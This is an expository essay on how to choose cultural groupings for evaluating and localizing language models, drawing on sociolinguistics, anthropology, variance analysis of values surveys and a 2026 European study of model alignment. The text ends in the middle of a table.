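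It also cites research on how migrants and official advisors think about settling in. Migrants often group their questions by everyday topics, such as banking, transport or healthcare, while advisors think in steps, such as getting a residence permit before opening a bank account. This difference comes from having just arrived, which migrants from many countries share. For a chatbot that helps people settle in, "recent arrival" may be a more useful grouping than country of origin.

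A diaspora is harder to define when studying values. Turks in Germany may differ from Turks in the Netherlands, and people who migrated as adults may differ from their grandchildren. Ten countries of origin, ten destinations and three generations would make 300 groups to survey.

### Generations

Age is one of the easiest groupings to study because nearly every survey records it, but Liu and colleagues single out the lack of age groups in datasets of social norms as a gap. Norms about how to address a teacher or when to reply to a message may differ between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old in the same town. A dataset without age groups would record only one version or a mixture of both.

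Hofstede thought children learn their basic values from their parents, which is a reason to expect small differences between generations. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* partly tests this by comparing students with their friends, parents and grandparents in eight areas of attitudes and behavior. There were many links between generations of a family in religiosity, environmentalism, politics and health, but not in the other four areas. Students resembled at least one of their friends in most areas.

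Families seem to pass on some parts of culture more than others, but friends may be alike because they chose each other. A strong correlation between parents and children also doesn't rule out a gap between generations. If every student were exactly two points less religious than their parents, the most religious parents would still have the most religious children, and the correlation would be perfect.

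A single survey also can't show whether young people differ from older people because of their age or because of when they were born. Repeated surveys help separate the two because researchers can follow people born in the same years as they age. This matters to developers because a profile of today's 20-year-olds will still fit 20-year-olds in ten years if the difference is due to age, but will fit 30-year-olds instead if it is due to birth year.

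The evidence for generational units is weak for everyday etiquette. Borah and colleagues found no significant effect of age on people's judgments, although their method may have understated it.

### How far to divide

The main objection to all these units is that every group can be split again. Catholics differ by country, Filipino Catholics by region, and those in Manila by class and age. Pawar and colleagues describe a dataset of the slang of Korean pop music fans, who share no territory or ancestry. If fans can have a culture, the idea of a cultural group sets no minimum size. Repeated splitting would end with individuals, and Hofstede thought that individuals have personalities rather than cultures.

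The usual reply is that a system's purpose determines which unit to use. Liu and colleagues say that the relevant elements of culture vary between tasks, and they offer their taxonomy as a checklist for developers. Adilazuarda and colleagues make the related point that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, and that the situation makes one or another more salient, typically in contrast to some other group. On this view, developers can choose a unit without deciding what a user's real culture is: a service for bereaved people should distinguish religions, a recipe assistant should distinguish regions, and a tool that explains slang should distinguish generations.

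Choosing groups by purpose works well for localization, where the audience and use are known. But purpose is a better guide to what kind of group to use than to how broad it should be. A bereavement service, for example, still has to decide whether to treat all Catholics alike or to distinguish Filipino from Polish funerals.

Data can help with that decision. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) evaluates language models with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists developed in the 1980s. The method examines how much people agree across a set of questions. If one shared set of answers explains most of their agreement, researchers can treat the group as one culture on that topic and have little reason to split it further. If the group has two camps, like the people who answered 9 and 2 in the opening example, an average of the whole group would be misleading.

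Sample size also limits how finely a population can usefully be divided. In that example, the average of 1,500 people would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points at 95% confidence. For a minority of 45 people with the same spread of answers, the margin would be about 1 point, and for a quarter of that minority, about 2 points. Even if a finer group would in principle describe its members better, it may describe them worse in practice once the measurement error exceeds the difference the split was meant to capture.

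Many of the differences between groups may be small. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares groups by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 variables. On average, the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93%, and the typical difference between them was one-twentieth of the scale. This weakens the case for countries as much as the case for the alternatives. But these figures summarize many topics, and differences on a single topic, such as the importance of religion, can be much larger. A developer would do better to check which grouping matters for a particular topic than to choose one for everything.

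The argument that the right unit depends on a system's purpose is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. The same person may ask about a recipe, a funeral and a tax form within an hour, usually without mentioning their religion or region. Pawar and colleagues argue that such a system first has to recognize the context and determine whether culture matters, as it does in judging hate speech but not in mathematics. They add that most research so far has supplied the context instead of testing whether models can detect it.

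Sometimes a model can ask users what they want instead of inferring their religion from their country. Wingate and colleagues suggest that it could mention religious support as one option, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. A grieving user could then say what kind of help they want.

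## The case that culture is a practice and not a trait of a population

"Filipino Catholic" is a more precise label than "Filipino", but researchers use both in the same way. They assign people to a group and assume that its members share a culture. Zhou and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for groups of any size. In their view, culture is something people do together. People use words, clothes and manners to show who they are, and others accept or dispute it. Someone may do this differently at work, at home and at a funeral, so even a very narrow label isn't enough to determine how a model should treat them.

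Zhou and colleagues take this view from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies with social life. Sociolinguists also began with broad groupings and later found reasons to distrust them.

### From social categories to performance

*Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) describes three approaches to explaining why people in the same place speak differently. The earliest relied on surveys, such as William Labov's 1966 study of New York City, which compared pronunciation across social classes, including how often people said "thing" with a t. Speakers in higher classes used such forms less, and researchers found similar patterns in other cities. But Eckert writes that as these surveys multiplied, speakers became "bundles of demographic characteristics", a complaint much like the one critics make about national averages.

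From about 1980, researchers spent more time in communities, looking for the groups that people there recognized. Eckert did this in high schools in the Detroit suburbs, where students distinguished "jocks" from "burnouts". Jocks planned to go to college and built their social lives around school activities, while burnouts mostly took vocational courses and built theirs around the neighborhood and the city. Jocks tended to come from better-off families, but there were enough exceptions for Eckert to separate the effects of the parents' class and the student's own group. Students' use of three sound changes spreading outward from Detroit correlated with their own group, not their parents' class.

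This favors local groups over broad ones, but the local groups were also too coarse. Only about half of the students called themselves jocks or burnouts. One small clique of burnout girls, proud of being wilder than the rest, used more nonstandard forms than anyone else, including the boys. When Eckert added cruising in Detroit to her statistical model, it predicted urban speech better than students' group did, although the group still had a significant effect.

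More recently, researchers have studied what speakers achieve by speaking in a certain way. In Beijing, the linguist Qing Zhang compared managers at foreign-owned financial firms with managers at state-owned ones. Although the two groups shared a country, a city and a line of work, those at the foreign firms used a feature of Hong Kong and Taiwanese Mandarin that the state managers never used, and they avoided or toned down some typical Beijing pronunciations. Eckert concludes that they made themselves sound cosmopolitan and, by contrast, made the state managers sound local.

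Speech can also change quickly. In Bolton, England, several girls left a rebellious group at their high school for a wilder life. Within a year, their use of "were" in phrases such as "I were drunk" rose from 25% to 48%, while it stayed about the same among the girls they had left.

The textbook chapter *Language Variation and Change* (eCampusOntario) applies the three approaches to Maisie, a Canadian who usually pronounces the full "-ing" in words such as "walking". A survey researcher would attribute this to her being a young, white, middle-class woman. A researcher interested in local groups would point out that she is a jock, and that jocks tend to go along with authority. A researcher who studies performance would say that she is presenting herself as articulate and educated.

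All three explanations can be true at once. If middle-class women more often want to sound educated, class and gender will predict how Maisie speaks without including her reason for speaking that way. So someone who sees culture as a practice can accept that country predicts people's answers and still deny that a country's average answer is its people's culture.

### Bucholtz and Hall's five principles

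Zhou and colleagues build on five principles for studying identity that Bucholtz and Hall proposed in *Identity and interaction* (2005). Bucholtz and Hall define identity as how people position themselves and others socially.

1. Emergence: identity comes out of interaction. The Bolton girls became a separate group partly by talking differently from their old friends.
2. Positionality: people have identities at several levels at once. A student can be a woman, a burnout and, for the length of one conversation, the person giving advice.
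3. Indexicality: people build identities from signs that point to social meanings, as an accent can point to a region.
4. Relationality: an identity has meaning only in relation to others. The managers at foreign firms sounded cosmopolitan because other managers didn't. It also matters whether other people accept an identity as genuine, and whether those with authority recognize it.
5. Partialness: every account of an identity is incomplete. Identity is partly deliberate, partly habit and partly what other people perceive, and researchers see it from a position of their own.

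Emergence conflicts most directly with the usual country design. Hofstede traced what people do to values learned in childhood, while Bucholtz and Hall describe identity as "the product rather than the source" of what people say and do. National averages still have meaning under emergence. Hall's research page at the University of Colorado Boulder, *Language and Identity*, describes people as improvising within social constraints, and people who live under the same laws and go through the same schools share many of those constraints. On this view, an average summarizes what people have done under those conditions but doesn't explain why any of them did it.

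Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers could derive cultural categories from data instead of fixing them in advance. This would avoid grouping people by country when their cultural differences don't follow national borders. However, a developer who then assigned users to these categories would still be predicting their behavior from group membership.

Their account also extends a theory of identity to culture in general, and identity and culture don't fully overlap. People may use an accent to show who they are, but they rarely use Celsius for that purpose. The theory fits etiquette, slang and dress better than it fits conventions such as units of measurement.

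### How a word comes to stand for a group

Zhou and colleagues explain indexicality with the words "pop" and "soda". Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", so using the word is evidence that a speaker comes from there. Linguists call this a first-order index. Once people notice the pattern, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes cultural knowledge, called a higher-order index. A New Yorker can then say "pop" to imitate a Midwesterner, and a Midwesterner who has moved to New York can keep saying it to show where they come from.

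The meaning of a form also depends on who uses it and with whom. Eckert describes an experiment in which listeners thought southerners who said "walking" sounded pretentious and northerners who said "walkin'" were trying to sound folksy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Asian American high school students who put on a "foreign" accent. The accent could be a way to accommodate immigrant parents, or it could be mockery when used with classmates. A list of which forms each group uses would miss these differences.

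### Do mined facts record only stereotypes?

Some researchers collect cultural knowledge by searching social media and other websites for statements about groups. They typically end up with sentences of the form "In this group, this belief is widely accepted." Zhou and colleagues claim that such work "can only learn stereotypes". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A custom is different from the belief that a group has that custom.
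2. People write sentences such as "Midwesterners say pop" because they have noticed a link between a group and a habit, perhaps while describing their own culture shock.
3. A collection of these sentences therefore records what the writers believe about the group, and only indirectly what the group does.
4. Labov defined stereotypes as the features of speech that people talk about.
5. The collection therefore consists of stereotypes.

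The conclusion follows if "stereotype" has Labov's meaning, but a stereotype in that sense can be true. Most readers would take the word to mean that the mined statements are false or exaggerated, which the argument doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues also qualify the claim by saying that researchers who mine such text are "primarily" studying stereotypes. They think the datasets can still be useful, because beliefs about a group come from things its members did.

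Such beliefs can persist after the facts behind them change. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That image comes from the immigrant working class of an industrial city, but many residents now work in healthcare or higher education.

Mining also favors whatever strikes people as unusual. Suppose 90% of people everywhere greet their neighbors, while 30% of workers in one country take off their shoes at the office, compared with 2% elsewhere. Visitors will write about the shoes, and a system that mined their posts might record taking them off as the country's custom, although 70% of workers there don't do it. The system would probably miss the greetings. This is a stronger objection than the one about stereotypes, because it holds even if every post is accurate.

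Both objections apply only to text about cultures. When someone in Ohio writes about spilling pop on the couch, the sentence is direct evidence of how that person speaks. Researchers could compare how often people in Ohio and New York use the word "pop" without relying on anyone's opinion of Midwesterners. Language models train on this kind of text too, so the argument doesn't show that they can learn only stereotypes.

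Some cultural facts also exist as explicit rules. For example, Jewish dietary law forbids eating meat with milk. A text that states this rule is good evidence that the rule exists, but not of how many people follow it.

### Thin and thick description

Even direct evidence of behavior may not reveal what the behavior means. *The Interpretation of Cultures*, by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, another boy winks at a friend, and a third closes one eye to make fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. A thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description explains that one boy is sending a secret signal and another is mocking him.

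A wink communicates something only because other people know what winking means, so Geertz concludes that culture is public and doesn't exist in anyone's head. He rejects the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's definition of a society's culture as whatever someone has to "know or believe" to behave acceptably to its members. Many tests of language models rely on something close to Goodenough's definition, because they check whether a model knows the right answer about a group. If Geertz is right, a model could pass all of these tests and still mistake an involuntary twitch for a deliberate wink.

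Another of his examples shows how little a group label may explain. In Morocco in 1912, Berber robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of the stolen goods. He and the sheikh who protected him seized the robbers' flock, and the two sides agreed on damages of 500 sheep. The French authorities, who had banned such pacts, didn't believe his story, so they jailed him as a spy and took the sheep.

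This outcome depended on how three understandings of the same events conflicted, so average Jewish, Berber and French values wouldn't explain it. Geertz adds that the people involved could have acted differently. For example, the robbers' tribe might have fought instead of negotiating.

Adilazuarda and colleagues apply Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description to language models, but they change it slightly. In their version, a thin description is an outsider's view and a thick one includes people's own explanations. For Geertz, an outsider can write a thick description, since anthropologists interpret other people's interpretations. By his definition, researchers who recruit local annotators may still get thin descriptions if they ask only what people in the annotators' country believe.

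Adilazuarda and colleagues also argue that cultures with little presence online are more likely to be described there by outsiders, and thinly. This suggests that the argument about stereotypes matters most for these cultures. Midwesterners write plenty of posts about their own drinks, but a small community whose members seldom post may appear mainly in other people's travel stories.

### Studying norms in dispute

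Zhou and colleagues propose studying culture as a practice by looking at conversations in which people share, enforce or contest norms. They give an example from the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton, who studied Latina high school students in rival gangs. A girl named Lupe asked another girl, Patricia, in Spanish what she was looking at. Patricia replied in English, telling Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because it wasn't good enough. Patricia was disputing Lupe's claim to be authentically Mexican, but both girls treated Spanish as a sign of being Mexican. A survey that recorded each girl's ethnicity and language would miss the dispute.

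Researchers could look for similar exchanges in online comment threads, where votes and user labels show whom people side with. But Mendoza-Denton also knew about the girls' gangs, posture and makeup, which a comment thread wouldn't record, and votes would reflect the views of whoever uses the site.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* proposes comparing how people use an idea such as freedom or authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk, while keeping nationality as one layer among several. Most of the prominent benchmarks among the 20 it reviews test factual knowledge or shared preferences. Some of its examples of tests that treat culture as something people perform are doubtful, because it also classifies one of them, BLEnD, as a test of factual knowledge, and another, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models. Researchers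 therefore have few existing tests of this kind to build on.

A model also can't take part in a culture the way a person can. Zhou and colleagues discuss an AI-generated podcast in which one host mentions the old films "your grandma might watch". A human host could build rapport this way by drawing on personal experience, but a model has none. The same problem affects prompts that tell a model it is a citizen of some country, since the model may give typical answers but has never lived there.

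### Localization

Zhou and colleagues think researchers are far from building culturally competent systems. For much current work, they recommend localization, which means fitting a system to a stated audience and use. For a healthcare chatbot, they note, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. Someone of any nationality who doesn't know what "hypertension" means needs plainer wording, which developers can provide.

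They offer this as an illustration and don't test it. A developer could test it by asking users what they would do after reading the chatbot's advice, then checking whether medical literacy or nationality better predicts misunderstandings. Nationality or location would still matter for some answers, such as which emergency number to call. Medical literacy is also closer to a skill than to a culture, so the example may show that culture isn't always the most important difference between users, rather than identify a better unit of culture.

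How far a system should adapt also depends on what it is used for. A recipe app can suggest local substitutes for ingredients, but a healthcare app that adapts to a patient's presumed culture risks stereotyping them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the healthcare app adopt "cultural humility", which could mean asking patients about their beliefs instead of assuming them.

Localization still uses group labels. Two of their other examples are a shopping agent that respects religious dietary laws and an image generator that shows the local currency. The agent needs information on which dietary laws the user follows, and the image generator needs a country. Developers have to justify each label by the task, much as Liu and colleagues advise.

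### A 2026 proposal that keeps the proxies

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) also accepts that culture is a practice but keeps countries, languages and surveys as "partial windows" onto it. It proposes studying "communicative ecologies", the social and technical conditions in which people use language, including institutions, writing systems, media and communities. It recommends evaluating models in five ways instead of with a single score.

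| Part of the evaluation | Common shortcut | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Give only a country or language | Report who wrote the questions, in which variety of the language, and whether they cover minorities |
| Question format | Use only multiple choice or rating scales | Add open answers, comparisons between pairs of answers and close analysis of errors |
| Realism | Ask isolated text questions | Add conversations, web tasks, images and video |
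| Validation | Rely on experts or automatic scoring | Involve native speakers and communities, and analyze their disagreements |
| Adaptation | Call a model "culture-tuned" without details | Publish the source of the training data, the intended population and the trade-offs between groups |

Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. Bagheri Nezhad cites a translated knowledge test on which models' rankings could change when researchers counted only the culturally sensitive questions. In another study, AI agents showed much less cultural awareness when browsing live websites than in simpler tests. These results support Bagheri Nezhad's recommendation to limit claims about cultural competence to the settings tested. They don't show that following all five recommendations produces better systems. The paper synthesizes more than 50 others and reports no experiment of its own.

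"Communicative ecologies" is also so broad that it gives developers little help in deciding what to study first. The recommendations in the table are more useful, because a benchmark sorted by country could adopt most of them. Bagheri Nezhad adds that researchers should keep updating benchmarks as norms change, and treat cultural alignment as ongoing localization instead of a one-time correction.

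### Can a practice be benchmarked?

A benchmark normally gives every model the same questions and checks the model's answers against a fixed key. If culture keeps changing and depends on the situation, it is hard to see how any key could be right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a single ground truth is "troubling" for people who want to build general systems.

Geertz preferred to speak of "appraisal" rather than verification, but he still thought some accounts of a culture were better than others. He judged an account by whether it distinguished deliberate winks from involuntary twitches. A benchmark could apply a similar test by presenting the same words in two settings and asking what the speaker is doing. For example, a student might put on a foreign accent with her immigrant parents in one scene and with classmates in the other. A model that explained both in the same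 way would fail. Such a test wouldn't need a list of each group's beliefs, although people would still have to judge the explanations.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* recommends keeping disagreements in the data and accepting more than one answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people find a remark offensive and 40 don't. A majority vote would record the remark as offensive, while a better record would keep both judgments and people's reasons for them. Researchers could then give a model credit for describing the dispute accurately. But they would still have to choose the 100 people, and so decide whose views to represent.

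Both methods make it harder to compare results across studies, because scores depend on the scenes and the judges. Bagheri Nezhad therefore keeps multiple-choice questions as well.

Localization largely avoids the objection, because developers test only whether a product works for its intended users. But the results don't support general conclusions. A good result for a healthcare chatbot in Lagos is weak evidence about a recipe app in Lima, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single audience or use to test. Developers may also leave out small groups they don't consider worth the cost.

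Localization could also hide problems that many products share. A team testing one product in France might notice that the answers seemed wrong, but would need comparisons between countries, such as Luther and Brown's, to discover that the answers leaned toward the United States.

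## How much values differ between countries and within them

Comparing a model with national averages is worthwhile only if people in different countries tend to hold different values. They do, but people in the same country usually differ from each other much more. Researchers measure both differences with variance, which describes how spread out the answers are.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of a set of answers is the average of their squared distances from the mean. If two people in one country answer 2 and 4 to a question, and two people in another answer 6 and 8, the overall mean is 5. The squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the total variance is 5.

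The two countries' averages are 3 and 7. Each is 2 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 4. Each person is 1 away from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 1. The two parts add up to the total:

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

Country explains 4 / 5, or 80%, of the variance in this example. In surveys of values, the split is closer to the reverse.

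### Estimates from surveys of values

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's dimensions of power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. They sorted the results into 32 countries and groups of countries. Country explained 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the dimension, which left about 80% within countries. Steel and Taras (2010), in *Culture as a consequence*, had earlier analyzed 508 studies and estimated that up to 90% of the variance was within countries.

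Taras and colleagues then sorted the results in other ways, to see whether another grouping would separate people's values better than country.

| Grouping | How it compared with country |
|---|---|
| Occupation (seven categories) | Explained about half of the variance in power distance, and more than country did in individualism, but less in masculinity |
| Education, decade of birth | Explained somewhat less than country in power distance and uncertainty avoidance |
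| Age, gender | Explained almost nothing |
| Economic freedom, long-term unemployment | Explained close to half of the variance in power distance |
| Corruption | Explained close to half of the variance in uncertainty avoidance |

Hofstede's questions on power distance are about bosses, which helps explain the result for occupation. A top manager and a factory worker have different reasons to worry about contradicting the boss. Occupation might explain much less about views on religion or family.

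Economic freedom, unemployment and corruption are facts about countries, so sorting by them still sorts people by where they live. These groupings could do better than country partly because Taras and colleagues matched each survey to conditions at the time, so a country could change groups as its economy changed.

They also favored other groupings over country because of the F-statistic, which adjusts for the number of groups. Country explained 18.5% of the variance in masculinity and occupation explained 12.8%, but occupation had the higher F-statistic (18.3 compared with 6.2) because it has only seven categories. The adjustment is reasonable, since dividing people into more groups explains more variance by chance. But it matters less to a developer, who can look up 32 national averages as easily as seven occupational ones.

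In a further analysis, Taras and colleagues used a statistical method to form the groups. This produced four groups for individualism, ranging from poorer and more collectivist to richer and more individualist, and seven or eight for the other dimensions. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away, though they think country may be the best grouping for language, food and traditions.

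### Why some estimates are much lower

Each data point in the analysis by Taras and colleagues is the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers. The 80% figure for variance within countries therefore mostly reflects differences among samples, not among people. Averaging hides differences between individuals, and it hid most of them in Akaliyski and colleagues' town averages.

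Hofstede acknowledged that nationality explained only 4.2% of the variance in individual answers in his IBM data. In *Fashion founded on a flaw*, McSweeney cites a recalculation by Gerhart and Fang that gives about 2% to 4%, although Taras and colleagues report its result as 1% to 7%. McSweeney also cites a review of research on individualism in which country explained 1.2% of the variance among individuals.

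An example with invented numbers shows how estimates of 4% and 20% could both be right. Suppose the variance among individuals is 100, of which 4 lies between countries, 16 between samples from the same country and 80 between people in the same sample. Country explains 4% of the variance among individuals. Now replace the individuals with sample averages, each based on 355 people, which was the average sample size in the data that Steel and Taras used. The last part shrinks from 80 to about 0.2, and the share that country explains becomes

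4 / (4 + 16 + 0.2) = 20%

The low figures may also understate how much country matters. People sometimes misread a question or would answer it differently a week later, and this noise counts as within-country variance. If noise made up half the variance in Hofstede's data, country would explain 8.4% of the rest. His respondents also worked for the same company, so they may have differed less from country to country than the general population does.

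### Agreement across countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of data, each of which measured values differently:

- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries
- 84,887 people from representative WVS samples in 62 countries

They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere considered values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring a country's shared culture.

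Fischer and Schwartz also checked two ways in which questionnaires could hide or create national differences, and neither explained the results. People may compare themselves with their compatriots, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country reports being disobedient. People in some countries may also choose extreme answers more readily.

Their findings show why a low country share can be hard to interpret. It can mean that every country is divided in much the same way, or that nearly everyone in the world agrees, which leaves little variance for any grouping to explain.

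People can also agree that a value is important while disagreeing about what it requires. Citing earlier findings that the importance of values varies more within countries than between them, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) studied how students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom understood values in concrete terms in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. A survey that asks only how important equality is would miss such differences.

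Answers overlapped less between countries than between groups defined by gender, age or education, according to Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, a summary of *A New Way to Look at the Data*. Country was still a weak way to divide people. British and Polish participants, for example, had about 86% of their answers in common. The comparison didn't include occupation.

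### What a 20% share means

Suppose people's scores on some value have a total variance of 100, and country explains 20% of it. The variance is then 20 between countries and 80 within each country. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the spread in points on the scale. It is about 4.5 points for national averages and about 8.9 points for people within a country.

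If two countries' averages are 4.5 points apart and one person is picked at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country will score 4.5 points more on average. But scores also vary within each country, so the difference between the two people has a standard deviation of √(80 + 80), or about 12.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score in about 64% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

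Knowing someone's country also only slightly improves a guess about their score. Guessing the world average for everyone would give errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and guessing each person's national average instead would reduce that to 8.9.

The averages themselves are very precise. Reliability is the share of the variance among measured averages that reflects real differences between countries, rather than the luck of who took part. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents per country, it is

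20 / (20 + 80 / 1,000) = 0.996

A researcher could therefore be almost certain which of the two countries has the higher average, if people in both understand the questions the same way. The table shows both calculations for other country shares.

| Variance explained by country | Pairs in which the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher | Reliability of averages from 1,000 people |
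|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 53% | 0.924 |
| 4.2% | 56% | 0.978 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.996 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.999 |

Defenders and critics of national averages can therefore cite the same data. Even if country explains only 4.2% of the variance, a survey can rank countries reliably, which supports Akaliyski and colleagues' view that national averages are meaningful. But someone who guessed which of two people scores higher, knowing only their countries, would be right only 56% of the time, which supports McSweeney.

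The percentages in the middle column also depend on which countries are compared. With a 20% share, if the two countries were three times as far apart, the person from the higher-scoring country would score higher in about 86% of pairs. Country is a much better guide when comparing people from countries at opposite ends of the range than people from neighboring countries with similar averages.

### The ecological fallacy

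Treating a reliable national average as a reliable description of each resident is the ecological fallacy. McSweeney illustrates it with a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group only because its members have made firm decisions and disagree.

McSweeney also gives the example of DaimlerChrysler's chairman, who reportedly decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because he thought that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" didn't go together, even though most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

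In Robinson's study of immigration and literacy, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.12 among individuals but −0.53 among US states. Hofstede found a similar reversal in his data. Countries with more education tended to score lower on power distance, but IBM employees in developing countries were often more educated than their colleagues in rich countries and still scored higher.

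Steel and Taras suggest that Hofstede's result arises because schools teach the values of their own society, so more schooling should make people more typical of that society. They cite research in which more educated people were more individualist in the United States but less individualist in Japan. A model that applied the American pattern to Japanese users would adjust its answers in the wrong direction.

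They also think researchers fear the ecological fallacy too much. Later work traced Robinson's reversal to variables missing from his analysis, and inferences from groups to individuals are sound under some conditions. For example, researchers can safely compare the averages of an all-male group and an all-female group to learn about the effect of sex. Comparing countries this way is harder because their schools, laws and political systems also affect the averages.

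McSweeney objects to the stronger claim that national culture causes individuals to behave as they do. Hofstede's questionnaires recorded answers, not behavior, so even reliable averages can't show this.

### Who in Europe is closest to the models?

Research on values measures how people differ from each other. Alignment research also needs to measure how much people differ in how close their values are to a model's. In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues did this with data from the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They preferred it to the World Values Survey (WVS) partly because models may have memorized WVS questions and results during training.

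Their method had these steps:

1. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, covering subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights. Of these, 21 came from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and asks how similar the respondent is.
2. They put each question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked it 20 times in English, without naming a country, and used the most common answer.
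3. They left out eight questions that at least one model never answered.
4. They scored how close each person's answers were to each model's.

The score for one question is

1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's) / (number of possible answers)

If a person answers 2 and a model answers 4 on a five-point scale, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Scores range from 0.2, for answers at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, for identical answers. A person's alignment with a model is their average score across all the questions.

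The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. The formula gives higher scores to answers near the middle of a scale, so this doesn't mean that Claude's values are the most typical. If people were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that answered 3 would average 0.76, while one that answered 5 would average 0.60. Wightman and colleagues found that some of the higher-scoring models tended to choose middle answers.

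They therefore focused on how far each group scored above or below each model's average, and averaged these differences over the ten models.

| Grouping | Difference in alignment |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.0896 between Sweden (highest) and Bulgaria (lowest) |
| Religious denomination | 0.051 between Protestants and the lowest-scoring denominations, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians |
| Feelings about household income | 0.0385 between the most and least financially comfortable |
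| Gender | 0.0095, with women higher |
| Migration background | 0.0068, with people of Western background above average and those of non-Western background below |
| Ethnic minority status | People outside the ethnic majority scored 0.01 below the overall average |
| Generation | The youngest and oldest scored lower on average, but the pattern varied between models |

On five-point questions, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is equivalent to a little under half a step per question, while the migration gap is about one-thirtieth of a step. These comparisons somewhat favor country, because the highest and lowest of 30 countries are likely to be further apart by chance alone than the two genders.

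The models were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and professional jobs, and further from religious people. Wightman and colleagues think questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain part of this, because most models either answer in favor of equal rights or refuse to answer.

### Do countries differ only because their residents do?

Sweden has more Protestants and fewer Orthodox Christians than Bulgaria, and its people are richer on average. The gap in values between the two countries could therefore reflect the makeup of their populations. Wightman and colleagues tested this by giving more weight to people whose characteristics were unusual for their country, so that each national sample came closer to the social mix of the whole survey. For example, a Swedish respondent would count 20 times if someone with their characteristics had a 5% chance of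 living in Sweden, and twice if the chance was 50%.

The gaps between countries changed little. The standard deviation of the national averages fell by about 1% to 15%, depending on the model, and for six of the ten models the change could have been due to chance. So differences in income, education, age and the other measured characteristics don't seem to explain most of the gaps between countries.

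The result is less certain for religion. Religion had the widest gap in alignment of any social characteristic, but it also remained the least balanced after reweighting. This is a common problem with reweighting, which can't create a large group of Bulgarian Protestants from a survey that contains very few. The treatment of such rare cases also affected some countries' scores. Israel scored about 0.02 below average before reweighting. It rose to about average when the weights of people with rare characteristics were limited, but stayed near its original score when those people were dropped instead.

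### Country compared with 15 social variables

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's alignment score from their country, from 15 social variables, and from both together. The variables were:

- gender, generation, migration background and membership of the ethnic majority
- education, occupation and main daily activity
- income, feelings about household income and financial difficulties in childhood
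- religious denomination and religiosity
- political interest, urban or rural residence and time online

Each prediction was tested on people whose scores hadn't been used to build it. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in alignment with Mistral Large, 27.8% with Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% with the other eight models. For every model, country was at least on par with all 15 social variables combined.

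Country and the social variables together explained between 27.8% of the variance, for DeepSeek V4, and 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7, much more than either explained alone. For DeepSeek V4, country alone explained at most 22%, so the social variables added about six percentage points or more. A study that records only nationality or only social groups therefore misses a good deal of what determines whom a model resembles.

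The comparison may understate how much the social variables matter, because about a fifth of respondents had no recorded income and slightly more had no recorded time online, whereas country was recorded for everyone.

A more flexible method that could detect combinations, such as an effect of age found only in Poland, did little better than adding up separate effects, so social differences in alignment seem to follow much the same pattern across Europe. This may not hold elsewhere, since education has opposite effects in Japan and the United States.

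When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less of the variance for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium 3.5, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country explained much more than the social variables did.

They suggest that the wider set of questions may capture a country's politics and media as well as its values. For example, a Swede and a Bulgarian might both value equal treatment but disagree about whether gay couples should be able to adopt. Researchers who want to know how much country matters must therefore first decide whether opinions on such issues count as culture.

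### Alignment scores are not values

Because an alignment score measures the distance between a person's answers and a model's, none of these percentages shows how much people's values differ between countries. Two simple cases on a five-point question show how much the two kinds of variance can differ.

| People's answers | Model's answer | Variance in values explained by country | Variance in alignment explained by country |
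|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in country A answers 2 and everyone in country B answers 4 | 3 | 100% | None, because everyone scores 0.8 |
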